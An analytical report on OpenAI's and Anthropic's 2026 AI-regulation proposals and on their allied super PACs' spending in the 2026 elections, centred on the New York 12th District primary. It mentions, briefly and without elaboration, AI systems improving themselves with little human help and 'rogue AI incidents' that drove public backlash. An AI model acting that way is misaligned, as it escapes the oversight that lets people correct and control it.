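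The political argument for concessions is reasonable, because a bill needs a majority to pass and a company that wants Congress to act has to offer something to members who want fewer state rules. But Anthropic's draft was an opening proposal, and members who wanted weaker rules would have bargained down from it, so including so many concessions at the start was a poor way to get a strong law.

Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern about safety. He also suggests that Anthropic, which the Trump administration had recently targeted, wanted protection from arbitrary orders. The restriction on Fable 5 in June gave the company a good reason to want a judge involved, and the framework had already listed court enforcement as an option. The wish for protection explains the hurdles to blocking a model better than it explains the lack of standards for evaluators, because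 a better-qualified evaluator would make it harder for the government to act on a pretext.

| Question | OpenAI's blueprint, 2 June | Anthropic's framework, 10 June | Anthropic's draft bill, leaked 16 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would evaluate models? | CAISI before release, once it has the capacity; outside assessors periodically | The developer and at least one independent evaluator | Independent evaluators |
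| Who would check outside evaluators' qualifications? | CAISI | Government, by standards, ratings or possibly licenses | The evaluators themselves |
| Could the federal government block a model? | CAISI could not | Yes, by one of several possible routes | Yes, if a federal court agreed |
| Which state laws would it override? | Those on the same frontier safety risks | Only those on specific matters, and only after Congress passed very strong rules | Those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, and any allowing a state to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

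OpenAI's blueprint is stricter about outside evaluators than the bill Anthropic was circulating four months later, but even Anthropic's weakened draft goes further than the blueprint on blocking models. OpenAI may have become more open to a power to block models since June. Lehane wrote in July that many provisions of the proposals then before Congress were "worthy of support", though he did not say which.

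### Limits on how capable AI may become

By the time of the leak, Amodei was asking for something much more ambitious than the draft bill. In September, he had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Cimino said ideas from the essay were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

Amodei proposed principles for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) divides them into five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Evaluators who work inside a company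 would be much harder to mislead than the self-certified ones in the October draft.

OpenAI had raised the same danger in its June blueprint, writing that self-improving AI might become the defining safety problem of the coming decade. It asked CAISI to develop ways to measure progress toward self-improving AI, and wrote that no single company should decide how fast AI advances.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested defining the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

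Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. He said it would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could stay under the limit by using reinforcement learning to make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

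Kaplan's objection is serious, because a limit that leaves out one of the main ways of improving a model would not limit much. But the objection is about how to measure capability, and Kaplan's employer had already called for slower progress. The two companies agreed on the aim of the most far-reaching proposal either made that year, but disagreed about the method.

The two companies still differed over who should enforce the limits. OpenAI proposed an agreement among companies, while Amodei had set out principles for legislation. An agreement could take effect sooner than a law, but a company could leave it whenever a rival seemed to be getting ahead, and developers that never joined could ignore it.

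### What still separates the companies, and their networks

In its public positions, Anthropic still wants more power for the government than OpenAI does, and more freedom for states until Congress passes a strong law. It also supported state laws earlier and more consistently. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had caught up in its support for those laws, and its plan for certifying outside assessors was stronger than the one in Anthropic's draft. The leak made the difference over preemption less certain, because it showed that Anthropic might accept weaker federal rules than it had publicly demanded. Anthropic's revised wording should show how much weaker those rules could be.

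The political networks are not a reliable guide to the companies' positions. Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act and SB 315, as OpenAI had, but Transformer reported in June that the group was still spending on candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. By then, its largest donors, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, disagreed with OpenAI on state laws more than Anthropic did. A candidate backed by Leading the Future could therefore have won and voted against rules that OpenAI supported.

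Public First Action has a similar conflict with Anthropic. The group opposes preemption without a stronger federal law, but by autumn Anthropic was circulating a bill that would have overridden the RAISE Act in exchange for federal rules that many safety advocates considered too weak. Hashim lists Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, among the bill's critics. Public First Action's allied super PAC had spent money supporting his run for Congress. Anthropic may also have paid for public education opposing the kind of preemption in its own bill.

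## What the two networks' money achieved in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future and Public First spent about two-fifths of their primary election money on one race, Alex Bores's run for Congress. Public First supported Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost narrowly in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who wanted to regulate AI, so neither network got quite what it wanted.

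### The primary in New York's 12th District

In October 2025, Bores entered the race to replace Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district runs from 14th Street in Manhattan to the top of Central Park and is so Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose the next member of Congress. NOTUS described Bores as Leading the Future's first target and reported that the group released an advertisement against him late in 2025. Bond and McDaniel quote an early advertisement in which the group argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

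That is an investor's complaint, and few Manhattan Democrats were likely to vote on it. Other attacks concerned Bores's old job at Palantir, which he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. His campaign objected that a super PAC partly funded by a Palantir founder was attacking him for working there. The objection was fair, but the tactic made sense because Democratic primary voters are more likely to dislike Palantir than to have an opinion about preemption.

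By 19 February, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores, according to Bloomberg. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, then spent $450,000 to support him. Anthropic had announced a donation a week earlier, and later said the donation's terms ruled out any such use.

In early March, each network gave Transformer a poll for its article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*, suggesting that the network's own spending was effective. By then, Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million and Public First about $600,000.

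| Poll commissioned by | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | George Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |

A third poll, from Conway's campaign, also had Bores at 11 percent, which is some reason to think Public First's figure was too favorable to him. But Leading the Future's poll put Lasher, the eventual winner, last of the four. Prediction markets, which already had Lasher well ahead in March, did better than either network's pollster.

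Both networks then spent much faster. Six days before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) put the sums at $7.6 million against Bores and more than $10 million for him, with another $3.5 million pledged by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor.

Bores rejected the idea that two companies were fighting over him. "This isn’t one company versus another, this is one ideology versus another," he said in a statement carried by Newsday. He had an interest in saying so, since a candidate would not want to look beholden to Anthropic. But his donors included employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports his description.

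### Why the published totals differ

Press reports put the AI money in Bores's race at between $21.3 million and more than $29 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, for a total of about $23 million. The totals differ mainly because they count different groups.

| Total | Where it appears | What it most likely counts |
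|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Sledge | The Leading the Future and Public First networks only |
| About $23 million | Stan; NPR's updated figures | The two networks and Dream NYC, a super PAC with donors from both companies |
| $27 million | Rogelberg | All of these and Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back |
| More than $29 million | NPR's updated figures | All of these and some other technology groups |

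The arithmetic supports this reading. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million, according to Hashim and Irwin, so the lowest total leaves $13.1 million for Public First. Adding Dream NYC's $2.5 million to that total gives $23.8 million, and adding Larsen's $3.3 million gives $27.1 million. Of that, $18.9 million favored Bores. This matches a report in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) that three AI-focused PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting him. The report's figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, Molly White's database of political spending.

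The $21.3 million is the most useful figure for judging the "war" between Anthropic and OpenAI, because it covers only the two networks that the press treated as the companies' proxies. The $27 million in Rogelberg's headline includes a crypto billionaire's money and an OpenAI engineer's gifts to the side said to oppose OpenAI.

### The result in New York

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote. Bores finished a close second, and Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centers. On election night, he told the two companies he would not take his "cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. He has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

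Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner will probably vote much as he would have. Public First still lost the race, so it could not say it had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion", which Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg it had wanted to do.

After the vote, Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it had not caused Bores's defeat. The group may instead have seen little to celebrate because the winner shared Bores's views, and had nothing to gain by annoying him.

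Calvin also argued that the attacks had backfired, telling Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash carried him "to within a few thousand votes" of a seat in Congress. Bores became much better known, and a Democrat in Manhattan can benefit from attacks by Trump donors. But the group attacked him within about two months of him entering the race, when any little-known candidate would have polled badly. His supporters then spent almost $19 million on him, so their money could explain his rise more than the backlash does.

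It is also possible that the attacks decided the race as Leading the Future intended. The margin was a few thousand votes, so $8 million of hostile advertising might have changed the result, even if the publicity had earlier helped Bores. Nobody has published evidence that could settle this, such as regular independent polls or a comparison of voters who saw the advertisements with those who did not.

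Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, also put $10 million behind Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8.2 million, that brought spending against Bores to about $18 million, nearly as much as the $19 million AI groups spent for him. People who cite the race as proof that AI money cannot buy a seat usually compare that $19 million with Leading the Future's spending alone.

### What the advertisements talked about

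In most other races, the networks did not oppose each other, and AI was seldom the subject. A report reposted by News Times (2026) described the text of some advertisements as so generic that AI might have written it. This fits Koltai's finding that the networks' online campaigns often did not mention AI.

Public First's first two advertisements, on the day of Anthropic's announcement, supported Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts. Blackburn had led the vote against the moratorium on state AI laws, so the group had a clear reason to reward her. Neither senator needed much help to win renomination or a new office in a Republican state. The advertisements were also an early way to show Republicans that the group, led partly by a former Democratic congressman, would support them.

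The networks had a practical reason to avoid AI in their advertisements, since one about groceries or immigration will usually win more votes. Blue Rose Research, the polling firm run by David Shor, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had grown in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th.

Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that this spending "will certainly have an effect" on how members vote. He may be right, but he made this prediction in the spring, before any of the new members had taken office. Winning a primary with advertisements about other issues also doesn't show that voters liked the network's AI policy.

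### Most of the money went to primaries

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge. Primaries suit a group that wants influence more than publicity. Turnout is low, many voters know little about the candidates, and whoever wins the favored party's primary in a safe seat will very likely enter Congress and may stay for decades.

Leading the Future had an early success of this kind. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the group won all three Republican House primaries it had entered in Texas and North Carolina in early March, after spending at least $500,000 on each. Axios described all three seats as red and said the results all but guaranteed "three new pro-OpenAI lawmakers". In both the headline and that phrase, Axios repeated the mistake of treating the super PAC as OpenAI's. Its prediction was also wrong, because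 the North Carolina winner, Laurie Buckhout, lost in November to the Democrat Don Davis.

Two weeks later, the AI and crypto industries "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois primaries, according to an Associated Press report published by Fortune (2026). The crypto industry spent most of the money that went to losing efforts, including $10.3 million to oppose Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate primary. Leading the Future's losing candidate was Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman trying to return to Congress.

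In April the group promised $1.5 million for candidates in three more Republican-held districts, in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, and presented this as building on its victories (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026, *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*). By July it had backed 28 candidates; 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to the article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost.

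The much larger autumn spending that both networks seemed ready for at that point never came, although Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had suggested it might. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending, which would be about $3 million, had gone to general election races that independent analysts considered contested. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in total, mostly in safe seats, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left, according to WIRED's figures in Stan.

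Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". If an AI group's support had become embarrassing for candidates, staying out of close races would make sense. The networks also had an older reason to stay out, since contested general elections help decide which party controls Congress, and a group that wants allies in both parties makes enemies by entering one. Leading the Future had already annoyed both parties in the primaries. Both explanations are probably incomplete, because the group did eventually spend heavily in one contested race.

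### The results in November

Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, according to Stan. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Other counts of the spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, probably because they stop at different dates and include different committees.

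The loss was part of a large Democratic victory on 3 November. Democrats won both houses of Congress and took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to the Associated Press count in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932.

According to Stan, Fortune looked at the closest races and found that most Republicans supported by either AI network had lost. Looking at close races is reasonable because money might matter there, but in a year like 2026 most Republicans in those races were going to lose with or without an AI group's help.

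Molly White used a broader method, sorting races by their ratings from the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, on 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. She counted races rated "toss-up" or "lean" as competitive and those rated "likely" or "solid" as having a favorite. Using ratings from before the vote prevents an analyst from deciding afterwards that every lost race had been hard to win.

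The morning after the election, White (2026) reported results from twelve competitive races in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Those sums are a poor measure of what Leading the Future and Public First achieved, because the crypto industry spent more than $64 million of the losing money on one race, the Ohio Senate race that Sherrod Brown won. A third AI group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, supplied the AI money in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. The two networks had put money into five of the competitive races that White reported as decided.

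| Race | Network | What it spent | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Lost |
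| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |

Leading the Future spent about $5.3 million in these races, all of it on candidates who lost. Public First spent $960,000 on the losing side and $863,000 on the winning side. Five races are too few to say much about either network's skill. The results mostly follow party. Four of the five bets were on Republicans, and three of those lost, while the one bet against a Republican succeeded.

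The network also contributed little to the successes. In Nebraska, the crypto network Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Ricketts's opponent in the general election, about fifty times what Public First had spent on Ricketts in the primary. In Colorado, Larsen's super PAC had also spent $977,000 helping the winner, Manny Rutinel, in the primary.

### How a high win rate can hide losses

A political network can report that nearly all its candidates won even if most of the money it spent in contested races supported losers. Suppose a network backs 30 candidates. It gives modest help to 25 who are certain to win, spends a little on two who win close races, and spends heavily on three who lose close races.

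| Type of race | Candidates backed | Winners | Spent on winners | Spent on losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 25 | 25 | $5 million | $0 |
| Contested | 5 | 2 | $1 million | $9 million |
| All | 30 | 27 | $6 million | $9 million |

Ninety percent of the network's candidates won, but 90 percent of its money in contested races went to candidates who lost. The win rate gives $200,000 spent on a certain winner the same weight as $3 million spent on a doubtful one, so a network can raise its rate cheaply by adding safe candidates.

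Fairshake's spokesman told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Her counts add up to 92 races, one fewer than the spokesman's. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to losing candidates.

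Public First's record has the same weakness. It had won ten of eleven races (91 percent) by July, but the $13.1 million it spent on Bores, who lost, was about half of everything its super PACs had spent on elections by December. Leading the Future won 25 of 26 decided primaries (96 percent), not counting its successful campaign against Bores.

The Bores race also shows a problem with counting successes at all. White's database counts a network's goal as achieved if a candidate it supported won or one it opposed lost. By that rule, Leading the Future achieved its goal in New York, although the seat went to a supporter of the same law.

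Victories in safe seats are not evidence that the network influences elections. The spending may still be useful, because a member of Congress who was never in danger of losing may be grateful for it, or may want to avoid having the same money spent against them next time.

### What the networks said about their results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. That fairly describes what happened to Leading the Future's largest bet, and the next Congress will probably be friendlier to regulation. But Public First also backed Republicans, some of whom lost, presumably for the same reasons as Graham. Her defeat therefore doesn't show that voters rejected Leading the Future's policies, any more than Marques's defeat in Alabama shows that they rejected Public First's.

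In March, Brad Carson had gone further, telling Transformer that the result of Leading the Future's nearly $2 million "effort to smear" Bores was that "he's leading the primary". Carson was relying on his own group's poll, and the final result did not support his claim.

Leading the Future mostly claimed credit in the spring, when it was winning primaries. After the first three, it told Axios that it was "proud to back three successful candidates". Throughout, it described its purpose as electing supporters of a national framework for AI. By that standard it could call its safe winners a success, since many of them will sit in the next Congress. But the standard is easy to meet, because supporters of strict federal rules, probably including Lasher, also support a national framework.

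### Effects on who won

Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told Bond and McDaniel in June that the AI groups' spending was "a real experiment" in whether money could sway these races. There is no comparison group to show how each candidate would have done without the money, and the national swing to the Democrats in November was large enough to hide any plausible effect of a few million dollars.

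Other rich donors also lost that night. The candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, as did the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson in their own races, according to Gioino (2026), *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*. These losses make it harder to argue that voters were punishing candidates specifically for AI money.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) argues that AI hurt the candidates who lost. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. But the article doesn't give the number of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. If most House Republicans were boosters, most of those who lost would be too, whatever voters thought of AI. Newsweek's averages suggest that they were, at least on data centers, where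 Republicans leaned toward the booster end of the scale and Democrats toward the skeptical end.

The votes on data centers themselves are much better evidence of public opinion, because the question was on the ballot. Voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Such consistent opposition must have included many Republicans. Democrats also used the issue against individual opponents. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas, had promised an immediate moratorium on new data centers, and Brown called his opponent in Ohio, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers".

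Two journalists disagree about how much AI mattered in the races for office. In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) describes anger at the Trump administration's support for big technology companies as a "powerful thread of discontent" in the vote, though he reports that voters in exit polls complained about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

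Hashim is probably closer to the truth about Congress, because prices and corruption explain the national result without AI. But the two accounts overlap. A voter angry about electricity bills may blame a data center, a connection that Democratic advertisements encouraged, and may also see the data center as a favor to the rich. A Democratic consultant told Newsweek that the tax breaks for data centers left people feeling that their builders had "worked the system".

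Neither network can take credit for the votes on data centers. Public First campaigned mainly for safety rules for frontier developers, and a person can oppose a data center because of its water use without having an opinion on those rules. Leading the Future was on the losing side, and late in the campaign its data center super PAC, Building the Future, spent $400,000 on Graham. That spending may have helped Andrews make her case, though nobody has shown that it lost Graham votes.

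Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, according to Newsweek, while all the AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Even if AI did change votes in November, most of the money spent persuading voters about it came from outside the two networks.

The networks are more likely to have changed results in the primaries, especially those with no incumbent or famous candidate, where half a million dollars is a large sum. Leading the Future may have made one or two of its three March victories possible, but it chose its candidates knowing who was likely to win, and the public record does not show which of them would have lost without its support.

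### Effects on candidates' positions

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that anyone who pushed for AI regulation without consulting the industry would become a target, while Public First signaled that they would have support.

Most of the visible examples from 2026 suggest that Leading the Future's threat did not make politicians more cautious about AI regulation. Axios reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state Senate in June. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI, which is far stricter than anything in the RAISE Act, and won his race.

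Leading the Future changed its position more than the politicians it was trying to influence did. By the end of the year, it was supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act and state laws it might once have opposed. Hashim and Irwin take this as a sign that voters' demand for regulation had become too strong for any amount of super PAC money to overcome.

These examples overrepresent politicians who defied the threat, because those who give in usually don't make news. Bores warned before the primary that the spending would discourage other state lawmakers and members of Congress from regulating AI. If a legislator read about the $8 million and decided not to introduce a bill, no campaign record would show it. The threat may have deterred some legislators even though it failed to deter those who spoke up.

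It is also hard to tell how much Public First's promise of support influenced candidates. Many came to favor AI regulation in 2026, but they already had a good reason to, since about seven in ten Americans had wanted more of it before the group existed. The prospect of help from Public First may have made some candidates less afraid of Leading the Future. White expected the winning side to use its victories to frighten other candidates, but the New York result gave neither network a clear victory.

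### Effects on attention to AI

The money's clearest effect was probably publicity. A crowded primary in one safe district became national news because the AI industry was spending there. Bores told the Arizona Capitol Times that the result showed that an issue people thought of as "minor or latent" was "actually at the forefront", and he told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as Bot Mutiny relays. The amount of coverage supports him, though a losing candidate has reason to find some benefit in the campaign.

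The advertisements can't have done much of this directly, since so few of them mentioned AI. Coverage of who had paid for them did more. The coverage was awkward for Leading the Future, whose method depended on politicians noticing the money while voters noticed only the advertisements. It may have suited Public First better, because the group wanted AI to become an issue and believed the public was on its side.

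Even here, the money was one cause among several. Fights over data centers gave people a local reason to care about AI, and in mid-October Hashim and Irwin also pointed to a backlash against the "rogue AI incidents" of the previous few months. Before most of this, Blue Rose had found that AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th. In July, Axios reported that candidates were still not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.
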